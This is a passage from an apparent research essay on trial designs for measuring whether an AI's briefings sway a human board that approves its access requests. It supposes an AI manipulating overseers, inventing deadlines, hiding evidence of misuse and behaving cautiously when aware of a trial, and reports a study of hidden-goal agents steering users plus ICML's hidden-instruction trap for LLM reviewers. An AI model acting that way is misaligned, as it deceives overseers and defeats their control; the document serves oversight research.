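The difference between 71% and 77% is close to a direct estimate of a skilling effect after a session of about 15 minutes. Participants had nothing to gain from correct answers, and losing the AI mid-task may have annoyed them. A review board has more reason to persist. It also uses briefings for much longer, and no study here shows how a year of them would affect its judgment.

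Zhou reports that Budzyń and colleagues suggested skill loss may have inflated the apparent benefit of AI in earlier colonoscopy trials. A meta-analysis of 44 trials found adenomas in 44.7% of procedures with detection software and 36.7% without. Skill loss in the control arms could explain part of this 8-point difference, but only where the doctors in those arms had used the software before. Zhou points out that testing this would require checking each trial's design. The review board's experimenters can avoid this uncertainty by recording how many briefings each member had read before every control decision.

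### Colleagues who pass on what the AI told them

Wang and Baiocchi assume in their formulas that one person's decisions do not depend on the advice given to others. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails, because colleagues influence one another's view of an algorithm. On a review board, the influence can also be indirect, for example when a member cites last week's approval as a precedent.

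How much of the AI's influence reaches the control arm depends partly on whether a member it has persuaded can persuade others. This is probably more likely when the AI has given the member a striking piece of information that they feel compelled to share. It is less likely when the AI persuaded them through a long exchange, adapting to each objection, because the member doesn't acquire the AI's skill by being persuaded. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, persuasive effect rose with the number of factual claims, and a member can repeat a few of those claims without that skill. The listener may also trust the claims more when they come from a person with no stake in the request.

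Second-hand influence can distort the result even when it is weaker than the briefing itself. Suppose two reviewers judge each request separately, and only one gets the briefing, which raises that reviewer's approval rate by 12 percentage points. In a third of cases, the briefed reviewer mentions the briefing's arguments to the other, whose approval rate in those cases rises by half as much. The control arm's approval rate then rises by 12 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 2 points, so the measured effect is 10 points instead of 12.

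Colleagues can also affect each other without talking about the AI, and this can make the briefing's effect look larger than it is. In Wang and Baiocchi's example, an algorithm leads some doctors to fill more intensive-care beds, which leaves fewer for other doctors' patients. Similarly, the review board might have enough security staff to supervise only 100 grants of access a month. With 100 requests in each arm, it would like to approve 60 with briefings and 50 without, so ten have to wait. If all ten come from the control arm, its approvals fall to 40 and the measured gap doubles from 10 points to 20.

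Wang and Baiocchi's remedy is to randomize groups that are unlikely to affect each other. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that compared grouped and mixed assignment. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, had two policies for its paper reviewers. The conservative policy banned all LLM use, while the permissive one let reviewers use LLMs to understand papers and polish their own text. The organizers randomly chose 1,686 of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and assigned them only to reviewers under the ban. They also randomized individual reviewers, which produced 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each randomized group.

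Comparing two reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers. But reviewers of one paper can influence each other, so an LLM's effect on one review could spread to the other. Randomizing whole papers prevents this within the conservative group, because none of a paper's reviewers has permission to use an LLM. Average scores differed by only 0.01 between the two groups of papers and 0.002 within papers, on a scale from 1 to 6, so there is no sign that discussion among reviewers concealed a large effect.

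A company with several panels could measure this spread by randomly assigning each five-member panel to have either one or four members briefed, and recording each member's vote before and after discussion. If unbriefed members approve more requests when four colleagues are briefed than when one is, the AI's influence has reached them. With a single board, the experimenters can at least have members vote before they discuss a request, and ask them afterwards whether anyone mentioned a briefing. But members won't report arguments that they have forgotten came from the AI.

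### Refusal and selective submission

People who expect to do badly without AI may avoid the control arm. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in a trial with software developers (METR, 2026). Its earlier study, with data from February to June 2025, had found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). In August 2025, METR began a new trial with more recent tools and 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks in their own open-source projects. They described and submitted each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, then recorded how long the task took.

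With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. METR still thinks it likely that AI now speeds these developers up and that the trial underestimates the speedup, because it lacked the people and tasks that AI would help most.

More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others submitted such tasks but did not finish them when they were randomly assigned to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI arm.

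Another possible explanation is that METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50. A developer who would put up with slow work at the higher rate might refuse at the lower one. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause and the pay cut also contributed. The trial can't separate the two effects because METR didn't randomize pay. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made the recorded times less reliable.

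In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) checked whether the missing tasks could have changed the result much. Before random assignment, developers had forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. AI saved about 12% of the time on tasks where they expected it to save at least an hour, about 5% on the rest, and 6% overall. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that those had unusually large gains, which raised the overall saving to roughly 20%. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure, so the 20% shows how much selection could have lowered the measured saving and is not a corrected estimate.

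This problem may be smaller for overseers than for these developers. The developers chose their own tasks and bore the consequences of slow work themselves, while a board decides whatever requests arrive and its employer can make the trial part of the job. But the members who find it hardest to decide without briefings may also be the ones whom briefings influence most. Suppose briefings raise approvals by 5 points among 30 of a company's reviewers and by 25 points among the other 10, an average of 10. If those 10 decline to join, the trial will measure an effect of only 5 points and leave out the reviewers who most need checking.

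Refusing before the draw changes whose decisions the trial describes, but the two arms remain comparable. Avoiding a request after the draw is worse because it removes cases from only one arm, as would reclassifying weak control-arm requests as emergencies. If the experimenters know how many decisions are missing, they can still calculate limits on the effect. Suppose the board approves 60 of 100 requests in the briefed arm, while in the control arm of 100 it approves 46, rejects 34 and postpones the 20 that members find hardest. If it had decided all 100 control-arm requests, it would have approved between 46 and 66, so the effect of briefings on the approval rate lies between an increase of 14 percentage points and a decrease of 6.

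Three of the six ways METR lists to continue its research don't require people to give up AI for an experiment: studying existing records of AI use, asking developers better questions, and testing what AI agents can do by themselves. The review board would again have difficulty comparing periods if it studied records, and trusting self-reports if it asked people questions. Testing AI agents by themselves wouldn't measure influence on people.

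The other three are more useful to the board. More people should accept the control arm if experiments are shorter and more intensive, possibly with higher pay, and a board might agree to two weeks of occasional withheld briefings more readily than to a year. METR could also give developers fixed tasks. The board could similarly enter every eligible request automatically, so that neither members nor staff can hold one back. Finally, METR could randomize developers instead of tasks. This would reduce the selection of tasks, but METR expects it to worsen the selection of people, since some would face a whole trial without AI. It also expects effects to be harder to detect.

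Whatever design the company chooses, it can easily copy one feature of METR's trial by having members record, before each draw, how much they expect a briefing to help. If control requests with high expected help go undecided more often than similar briefed ones, the experimenters will know that the control arm is losing the cases that matter most.

### Covert use of AI

An overseer who agrees to decide without AI may use it anyway. In the ICML trial, the organizers assigned the LLM ban only to reviewers who had asked for it or said they would accept either policy. Yet in an anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) told Kim and colleagues that they had used an LLM, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive policy.

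Neither figure is exact. The 1,486 people who answered were a small minority of those invited, and the survey left out anyone the conference had caught breaking the ban. Some respondents may not have reported their AI use, even though the survey was anonymous. Of the reviewers who answered the question about their policy, 9.7% were unsure which one had applied to them.

ICML's organizers also hid instructions in each paper's file telling any LLM that read it to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would hardly ever use both by accident. The hidden instructions exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. The organizers rejected 497 papers submitted by offenders.

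The hidden instructions could expose only reviewers who gave the file to an LLM and copied its output without removing the requested phrases. In advance tests, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time, and reviewers could have read about the method during most of the review period. A low detection rate is therefore poor evidence that a control arm is free of AI influence.

Pangram, a program that classifies text as human or AI-written, gave a much higher figure. Among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, it classified 48.2% of sampled reviews as human-written and the rest as AI-generated or mixed. Under the permissive policy, it classified 35.4% as human-written. The program makes mistakes, and Kim and colleagues cite evidence that such detectors often classify human reviews polished by an LLM as AI-generated. It also can't detect when a reviewer asked an LLM to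 explain the paper but wrote the review unaided.

The difference in LLM use between the two arms depends on the measurement. It was 69 percentage points by the reviewers' own reports, but the difference in reviews that Pangram classified as containing AI-written text was only about 13 points. Kim and colleagues argue that reviewers ignoring the rules can't fully explain the near-identical scores, since the policy did change LLM use. But the confidence interval for the difference in scores within papers reaches up to 0.07 points. If the policy affects scores only through LLM use, dividing by the difference in use gives a rough estimate of the effect of use itself. The upper limit is then about 0.1 points if use differed by 69 percentage points and 0.55 if it differed by 13. A shift of 0.55 would be substantial on a scale from 1 to 6, so the trial is better evidence about the effect of a policy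 than about the effect of an LLM.

The same dilution could occur on the review board. If a briefing raises approvals from 50% to 60%, and members secretly get equally persuasive AI advice on a fifth of control requests, the control arm's approval rate rises to 52% and the gap between the arms shrinks from 10 points to 8. A smaller gap also takes more decisions to detect.

Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use often blamed their workload or unclear rules. Of the reviewers who did not use an LLM and explained why, 61.7% mentioned the policy, so a ban does influence behaviour. A board that meets in one room on company computers should be easier to supervise than thousands of reviewers working on their own. But ICML did not impose the ban on anyone who preferred the permissive policy, and a company may have to include board members who dislike deciding without AI. Kim and colleagues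 also cite a survey of 48,340 people in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules.

People also break rules that permit only some uses of AI. Of the ICML reviewers under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that it explicitly banned, such as having an LLM identify a paper's strengths and weaknesses. If members in the control arm could use AI to summarize a file but not to judge it, some would probably use it to judge the file too.

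The company therefore has to decide what counts as working without AI. A board member who consults another company's chatbot doesn't see the briefing but still gets AI advice, and the chatbot may repeat the framing in the request. If it runs on the same model as the AI under oversight, it might produce much the same arguments. If board members normally use other AI tools, the company could provide one approved tool in both arms and log its use. The trial would then estimate what the briefing adds to normal work. To find out how the board judges without AI, the company would have to remove every AI tool from the control arm and reduce the caseload so that members have time to work without them.

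If the experimenters discover that a member has broken the rule, they should record the breach and leave the decision in the control arm. ICML deleted the reviews that its trap caught under the conservative policy, but not the reviews, about 2.9%, that the same test flagged under the permissive one. Deleting so few reviews could hardly have changed the conference's results. But if a fifth of a small board's control decisions involved covert AI use, removing them would leave only the requests that members felt able to judge alone, and the arms would no longer be comparable.

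## What a difference between the arms shows about manipulation

Suppose no AI influence has leaked into the control arm, and the board approves 60% of requests with briefings and 50% without. The decision effect is 10 percentage points. To learn whether the briefings informed the board or misled it, the experimenters also need to know how the approved requests turned out.

The experimenters have to connect each decision with what the AI would do if it had the access. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* points out that reporting the effect on decisions next to the effect on outcomes makes it hard to judge the quality of the decisions. A board that approves more requests will usually see more misuse because the AI has more access, even if the board judges each request as well as before.

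### When the approval rate stays the same

The briefings could have influenced the board even if it approved 50% of requests in both arms, as the Dane County trial shows.

At a first hearing, a Dane County judge either releases the arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or imposes cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment scores three risks: missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so its results are interim.

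Judges imposed cash bail in 25.2% of cases without the assessment and 25.6% with it. The difference of 0.4 points has a standard error of about 2, so it could easily be due to chance. The counts in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* look different when the cases are split by what the assessment recommended.

| Recommendation | Cash bail without the assessment | Cash bail with the assessment | Change |
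|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

Judges became harsher where the assessment recommended bail and more lenient where it recommended release. The shift toward leniency was smaller, but it applied to nearly twice as many cases, so the two shifts almost cancelled out in the average. The 5.6-point rise in agreement with the assessment (standard error 2.0) is the best supported of these results, because the 3.4-point fall could by itself be due to chance.

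The researchers could divide the control cases this way because they had the unseen recommendations, and sealed briefings would serve the same purpose for the review board. But if the AI always argues for its own requests, agreeing with it is the same as approving the request, so the agreement rate adds no information. The experimenters would have to divide the requests by something else recorded before the draw, such as how much access the AI requested. For example, briefings might raise approvals of broad requests from 30% to 45% and lower approvals of narrow ones from 70% to 55%. With equal numbers of each, the board would approve 50% in both arms, but the AI would get much more access with briefings.

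The Public Safety Assessment is a formula with no aims of its own, so it influences judges without manipulating them. An AI could produce the same pattern on purpose, and the approval rates would not show that it was deliberate.

A trial might also find no difference because it has too few decisions, because the AI's wording of the requests influenced both arms, or because the AI knew about the trial and wrote cautious briefings. Even a large trial with clean arms and no shift in any group of requests is reassuring only about briefings like those in the trial.

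### Counting errors when a refusal hides the outcome

The board makes an error when it approves a request that leads to harm or refuses one that would have been harmless. Auditors can count harmful approvals, because the AI uses the access and leaves records, but not needless refusals, because nobody learns what the AI would have done. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. In Dane County, the problem affects people who had to post cash bail, because nobody can observe how they would have behaved on a signature bond.

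Random assignment offers a way around it. Suppose auditors follow 100 requests in each arm and find the following.

| Result | Briefed arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and harmless | 54 | 47 |
| Approved and harmful | 6 | 3 |
| Refused, so the outcome is unknown | 40 | 50 |

Let S be the number of requests in each arm that would be harmless if the board approved them. The draw takes no account of what the AI would do with the access, so apart from chance error S is the same in both arms. The board either approves a harmless request or needlessly refuses it, which means that

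S = 54 + needless refusals in the briefed arm,

S = 47 + needless refusals in the control arm.

Both right-hand sides equal S, so they equal each other. Rearranging gives

needless refusals in the briefed arm − needless refusals in the control arm = 47 − 54 = −7.

On balance, the briefings prevented seven needless refusals, although nobody can say which requests these were. They also led to 6 − 3 = 3 more harmful approvals. The total change is 3 − 7 = −4, or four fewer errors per 100 requests. In general,

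change in errors = change in harmful approvals − change in harmless approvals,

and auditors can count both kinds of approval.

The total number of errors in each arm is unknown. If all 40 refused requests in the briefed arm were harmful, the board made 6 errors with briefings and 10 without. If all 40 were harmless, it made 46 with briefings and 50 without. The difference is four errors in either case.

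Looking only at approved requests would lead to the wrong conclusion. Harm followed 10% of approvals in the briefed arm (6 of 60) and 6% in the control arm (3 of 50), which makes the briefings look damaging even though the board made fewer errors with them. An unchanged approval rate can also mislead. If the board approves 50 requests in each arm, and 10 of the approvals with briefings do harm compared with 4 of those without, the briefed arm has 6 more harmful approvals and 6 fewer harmless ones, or 12 more errors per 100 requests.

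The calculation assumes that the AI would use its access in the same way whether or not the board had seen a briefing, which is one reason to hide from the AI which arm a decision is in. It also treats every refusal of a harmful request as correct. The researchers acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen after each choice. For example, if the AI would have obtained the same data by another route, refusing its request did not prevent the harm.

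With this method, the researchers in Dane County found that the assessment made no statistically significant difference to judges' accuracy. They measured accuracy separately for missed court dates (18% of cases), new crimes (25%) and new violent crimes (5%). For each, they compared the total error rate and its two parts, the share of all cases in which a release ended badly and the share in which bail was unnecessary. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, so a large effect on accuracy is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

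The judges thus moved toward the recommendations without becoming measurably better or worse at their task. Always following the assessment would probably have made them worse, because the researchers calculated that it would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judges imposed. The researchers also looked for the best rule for when to show judges the assessment. The best they found was to show it only when the scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the assessment included a warning of violence. Even this rule would have lowered the error rate by only about 1 percentage point compared with never showing the assessment.

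### When outcomes improve or get worse

In the example with 54 and 47 harmless approvals, the briefings improved the board's decisions. The simplest explanation is that they contained useful information, such as which database columns a task needed. The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) also gives some reason to expect an improvement, because it found that people working with other AI tools performed better on average than people working alone.

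Better outcomes don't rule out manipulation, because an AI can use bad means to bring about a good decision. It might invent a deadline to get a harmless request past an overcautious board. The board then makes one fewer error, but it has responded to a false claim that could work just as well for a harmful request.

Deference can also improve outcomes. If 90% of requests are harmless, a board that approves everything will be right 90% of the time. That may be better than it would do alone, but the board would never stop the AI. The same meta-analysis found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so an improvement over unaided people is weak evidence that the people contribute anything.

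Harmful approvals need separate attention, because preventing them is the main purpose of the board. In the example they doubled from three to six, even though total errors fell. If the company considers one harmful approval as bad as *w* needless refusals, the briefings change the total cost by

3*w* − 7

per 100 requests. The cost rises whenever *w* is above 7/3. A company that considers a harmful approval five times as bad as a needless refusal should therefore conclude that the briefings made oversight worse.

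*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* weighs errors in a similar way. The researchers varied the weight given to unnecessary bail from a hundredth to a hundred times the weight given to a release that ended badly. The data did not favour the assessment alone over judges alone at any weight in that range, although the comparison was inconclusive for some weights.

Now suppose that 11 of the 60 approvals in the briefed arm do harm, compared with 4 of the 50 in the control arm. The briefed arm has 7 more harmful approvals and only 3 more harmless ones (49 rather than 46), so the board makes four more errors per 100 requests when it is briefed. On balance the briefings misled the board, and the company has good reason to stop using them, whatever the cause.

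This result doesn't show that the AI meant to mislead anyone. The AI may have misjudged the risks itself, or the board may have given too much weight to accurate facts. Checking the claims in the briefings can help separate these explanations. Careless mistakes should sometimes make a request look riskier than it is, so if nearly all the false claims favour approval, carelessness is a less plausible explanation. The AI could still be sincerely overoptimistic about its own requests.

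The experimenters can also test whether the false claims changed the board's decisions. They could check every briefing before the draw, then have staff remove the false claims from a random half of the briefings that contain any. If the board approves fewer harmful requests after reading the corrected briefings, the false claims were causing some of the harmful approvals. This test still wouldn't show why the AI made the claims.

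### When nobody can measure the outcome

Some harms take years to appear, and an AI that misuses its access may hide the evidence. If it hid every misuse during the trial, auditors would count 60 approvals as harmless in the briefed arm and 50 in the control arm. They would conclude that the briefings had prevented ten needless refusals, however much damage the AI had done. Comparing errors therefore requires logs that the AI can't alter and a follow-up period long enough for harms to appear.

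In other cases, people disagree about what counts as a bad outcome. The board may have to decide how much risk to customers' privacy to accept in exchange for faster work. Two auditors could agree on every fact about such a request and still disagree about whether approving it was an error.

If the company doesn't measure outcomes, a 10-point decision effect shows only that the board's approvals depend partly on the AI's account of its own requests. Either an honest note about two harmless columns or an invented deadline could produce this effect. The company can still have outside reviewers check a random sample of briefings against the original records, because they can find out whether a deadline existed without knowing how the task turned out. But reviewers may miss misleading emphasis if every sentence is true.

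A decision effect of zero would be even harder to interpret. In Dane County, the recorded recommendations showed shifts that were not visible in the bail rate, but without outcome data nobody could have said whether those shifts helped.

### How many approvals the briefing caused

The decision effect is an average over many requests, so it doesn't show whether a briefing caused any particular approval. Suppose the board approved a request that later led to a data leak, and the company wants to know whether the board would have refused it without the briefing. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2000) shows how far one can answer such questions with data on groups. It defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have happened without its supposed cause, given that both occurred. For the board, this is the share of briefed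 approvals that would have been refusals without the briefing.

The two approval rates don't determine this share, because boards that respond very differently to briefings can have the same rates. The table sorts 100 requests by what each of two boards would do with and without a briefing.

| What the board would do | Board that briefings rarely sway | Board that briefings often sway |
|---|---|---|
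| Approve either way | 50 | 10 |
| Approve only with the briefing | 10 | 50 |
| Approve only without the briefing | 0 | 40 |
| Refuse either way | 40 | 0 |

Each board approves 60 requests when briefed and 50 when not. For the board that briefings rarely sway, 10 of the 60 briefed approvals (17%) would have been refusals without the briefing. For the other board, 50 of the 60 would have been (83%), but briefings also turn 40 approvals into refusals, so the net increase is also 10 approvals.

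These two boards are the extremes. In a randomized trial, the limits for the probability of necessity (PN) are

(0.6 − 0.5) / 0.6 ≤ PN ≤ min(0.6, 1 − 0.5) / 0.6,

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. Tian and Pearl show that no narrower range follows from the two rates without further assumptions or data. Adding more requests of the same kind would measure the rates more precisely, but it would not narrow the range from 17% to 83%.

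If a briefing never turns an approval into a refusal, the range narrows to its lower end, 17%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It can fail even when the AI always argues for approval, because a briefing can draw attention to a risk that members had overlooked, or the AI can make them suspicious by pressing too hard. If approvals fall with the briefing in any identifiable group of requests by more than chance can explain, the assumption is false.

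Tian and Pearl connect their limits to a legal rule. Courts have often held someone responsible for a harm if exposure more than doubled its rate, reasoning that the exposure was then more likely than not the cause. Without confounding, more than doubling the rate does guarantee that the probability of necessity is above 50%, although the probability can also exceed 50% when the rate rises less. The board's approval rate rises only by a factor of 1.2. With 60% approval in the briefed arm, the rate in the control arm would have to be below 30% to guarantee that most briefed approvals depended on the briefing.

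Dividing requests into kinds can narrow the range considerably. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Cai, 2012) calculates limits within each group and then combines them, without additional assumptions. Suppose half of the board's requests are narrow and half are broad, with the approval rates below.

| Kind of request | Approved with briefing | Approved without | Share of briefed approvals that depend on the briefing |
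|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95% | 90% | 5% to 11% |
| Broad | 25% | 10% | 60% to 100% |
| All | 60% | 50% | 17% to 29% |

The overall rates are still 60% and 50%, but the upper limit falls from 83% to 29%. The board approves almost every narrow request without a briefing, so briefings can't have caused many of those approvals. For broad requests, the company now knows that most briefed approvals depended on the briefing. If the leak followed a broad request, this is fairly strong evidence, but not proof, that the briefing mattered for that request.

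Records from ordinary work can also help show how many approvals depended on the briefing. Suppose that outside the trial, members open the briefing for 50 of every 100 requests and approve 35 of those, and approve 20 of the 50 whose briefings they leave unopened. If these requests resemble those in the trial, where the board approved half the requests in the control arm, it would approve 50 of the 100 if it opened no briefings at all. Those 50 would include the 20 it already approves without opening the briefing, so the other 30 would come from the requests whose briefings were opened. The board actually approved 35 of those requests, so at least 5 of the 35 approvals (14%) depended on the briefing. Without briefings, it would refuse 20 of the same 50 requests, so at most 20 of the 35 approvals (57%) depended on the briefing.

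The same formula gives very different ranges for the two recommendations in Dane County. Among cases where judges saw a recommendation for cash bail and imposed it, between 16% and 100% would have ended in a signature bond without the assessment. Among cases where they saw a recommendation for a signature bond and granted one, between 4% and 17% would have ended in cash bail without the assessment. These figures ignore sampling error, so the true ranges could be somewhat different.

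The formulas above cover only two arms and a yes-or-no decision, but a trial may have three arms, and a board may also approve a request with conditions. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove the narrowest possible limits for treatments and outcomes with more than two values. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of what causes what can narrow the limits further. Neither method would let the company determine what caused a particular approval.

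### Comparing the AI with a neutral adviser

Any clear, confident advice might raise the board's approval rate, even if the adviser has no interest in the result. A third arm can measure this effect by giving the board a briefing from a neutral AI adviser, whose only task is to help the board decide well. Unlike the evidence-only arm described earlier, which removes argument altogether, this arm keeps the advice but removes the AI's stake in the decision.

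The clearest example is *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, an experiment with 233 people. Participants faced three hypothetical choices, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI agent for at least ten turns, then rated them again.

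The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three agents, all based on GPT-4o. The neutral agent was instructed to give unbiased help. The manipulative agent had a hidden goal of making the participant prefer one particular harmful option. It got 100 points for that option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. The third agent had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as inventing urgency or inducing guilt.

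| Agent | Purchases: moved to a harmful option | Purchases: moved to the good option | Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | Emotional problems: moved to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative, with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the detailed results. The abstract gives slightly higher figures for purchases (35.8% for the neutral agent and 62.3% for the manipulative one), but the pattern is the same.

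Choices about purchases got worse in 61.4% of cases after a conversation with the agent that had a hidden goal, and in 28.3% after a conversation with the neutral agent, which was trying to help. The hidden goal therefore accounts for about 33 points. Without the neutral agent for comparison, a reader might blame manipulation for the full 61.4%. For emotional problems, the hidden goal accounts for about 30 points. The list of tactics added nothing measurable to either figure, so searching briefings for known tactics could miss most of the danger.

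Both figures are large enough to support conclusions about individual choices. For purchases, Tian and Pearl's lower limit implies that at least 54% of the harmful shifts with the manipulative agent would not have happened with the neutral one. For emotional problems, the limit is 70%. Sampling error makes these limits approximate, and the true limit for purchases could be above or below 50%.

The researchers acknowledge that the neutral agent may have had biases of its own, which could explain some of the harmful shifts. People may also rate the same options differently the second time for no particular reason. Because every participant talked to an agent, the experiment can't separate these explanations or show whether neutral advice was better than none. The review board's trial would need both a control arm and a neutral adviser to find out.

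Suppose the results for 100 requests in each arm are as follows.

| Arm | Approved and harmless | Approved and harmful | Change in errors from the control arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 47 | 3 | – |
| Neutral adviser | 51 | 3 | −4 |
| The AI's own briefing | 54 | 6 | −4 |

Both kinds of advice reduce errors by the same amount compared with no briefing. But the AI's briefing leads to six more approvals than the neutral adviser's, and three of those six are harmful. The company could switch to the neutral adviser and keep the same improvement in accuracy without the extra harmful approvals. A two-arm trial comparing the AI's briefing with no briefing would have shown only that the briefing helped.

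The additional approvals don't prove manipulation. The AI may have more information about its task than the neutral adviser, and so be more convincing for good reasons. Giving both advisers the same case file reduces this difference in information. Reviewers can then look for relevant facts that appear only in the AI's briefing and check whether they are true.

A neutral adviser can also share the AI's faults. If it runs on the same model, it may make the same mistakes or favour the AI's requests. If it works from evidence that the AI selected, it may pass on a one-sided picture. Both kinds of briefing would then mislead the board in the same direction, and the difference between the arms would understate the manipulation. A different model with access to the original records would be better, though its neutrality would still need to be checked.

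### If overseers stand by their decisions

Someone could object that the trial treats the unbriefed decision as the board's real view, when it may only reflect ignorance. If the members learn that briefings raised their approval rate by 10 points, think it over and still support the approvals, the briefings may have helped them act on their own values. Calling this manipulation would put the experimenters' judgment above the board's.

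The objection is right that a difference in decisions doesn't prove wrongdoing by itself, and that the control arm is a baseline, not a standard of correctness. But members' endorsement is evidence against manipulation only if manipulation would make them less likely to give it, and it may not. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, 97.5% of the neutral agent's users found it helpful in choices about purchases, compared with 86.8% of the manipulative agent's users. If someone thinks an agent is equally likely to be neutral or manipulative, learning that one participant found it helpful raises the probability that it is neutral only to 97.5 / (97.5 + 86.8), or 53%. For emotional problems, where the figures were 87.2% and 86.5%, the probability stays at about 50%.

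People can call an agent helpful without endorsing a decision after careful thought, so these figures don't refute the objection. Those participants answered before the researchers told them about the hidden goals. Members who know how much the briefings influenced them might be more critical, or they might defend their votes to avoid admitting a mistake.

The company can make the members' reflection more informative by removing the AI from it. A month after the vote, it could send a random half of the approvals from each arm back to the board. Instead of an AI briefing, members would get a list of the facts, compiled by staff from original records, and a note of anything the material they first saw had misstated or left out. The approvals from the control arm would show how often the board changes its mind just because it has a second look and better information.

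If, on reflection, the board reverses 4 of 25 approvals from the control arm (16%) and 12 of 30 from the briefed arm (40%), the appeal to endorsement fails for those 12 briefed approvals. If it reverses about 16% in both arms, the objection is much stronger. Members who remember their first vote may stick to it, so giving the same requests to a panel that never saw the briefings would be a stricter test. A month may also be too short for the briefing's influence to wear off.

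For requests that depend on values, such as how much privacy to give up for speed, the best available standard may be what members support after reflection. That makes the source of their information even more important. If the AI writes the summary members use to reconsider its earlier briefings, their endorsement could be another effect of its influence.

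## How many decisions the comparison needs

If briefings raise the board's approval rate from 50% to 60%, a trial with 100 requests in each arm has only about a 30% chance of detecting the change. This chance is the trial's statistical power. A trial this small can also mislead when it does find an effect. Only a gap of about 14 points or more would be statistically significant, so any significant increase would overstate the true 10 points. Low power is common in research on training health professionals. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the median study had 25 participants and fewer than 1% of studies had 80% power to detect a small effect.

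### The basic formula

Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives a standard formula for comparing two proportions. Each arm needs

n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

decisions. Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates that the company expects with and without briefings. The significance level α is the probability of declaring an effect when there is none. The probability of missing a real effect is β, so the power is 1 − β. The two z values convert these probabilities into distances on the standard normal curve: zα is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and zβ is 0.84 for 80% power. For the review board,

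n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.10² ≈ 385,

or 770 decisions in total. A slightly different formula in Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), *Statistical primer*, gives 388 per arm, so the choice of formula hardly matters.

The size of the effect matters far more, because the number of decisions needed depends on its square. To detect a rise of 3 points, the threshold at which it agreed to call in outside reviewers, the company needs about 4,353 decisions per arm. Naqvi and colleagues advise planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They treat published effects as upper bounds, because studies with significant results are more likely to be published.

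Researchers usually accept a 20% risk of missing an effect (80% power) but only a 5% risk of a false alarm. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of whether AI helps people do harm should reverse these priorities, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. They recommend at least 95% power. The same argument applies to an AI that may be misleading its overseers. At 95% power, the board needs 637 decisions per arm instead of 385.

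### Overseers, unequal arms and covert AI use

The formula assumes that every decision is independent, but decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If the company randomizes overseers, it has to multiply n by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of decisions per overseer. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from lasting differences between overseers. With 20 decisions each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The company then needs 751 decisions per arm, which takes 38 overseers.

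At this correlation, even an unlimited number of decisions from one overseer provides no more information than 1 / 0.05 = 20 independent decisions. To reach 80% power, a trial with 20 overseers per arm would need 488 decisions from each, and a trial with 19 per arm could not reach it with any number of decisions. A company with eight reviewers, four in each arm, could at best expect to detect effects of about 22 points or larger. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* lists other design effects, for example for unequal caseloads and for overseers who switch arms.

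The company needs this increase in sample size only if it randomizes whole projects rather than individual decisions. With five requests per project and a correlation of 0.2 between requests in the same project, the design effect is 1.8, so each arm needs 139 projects.

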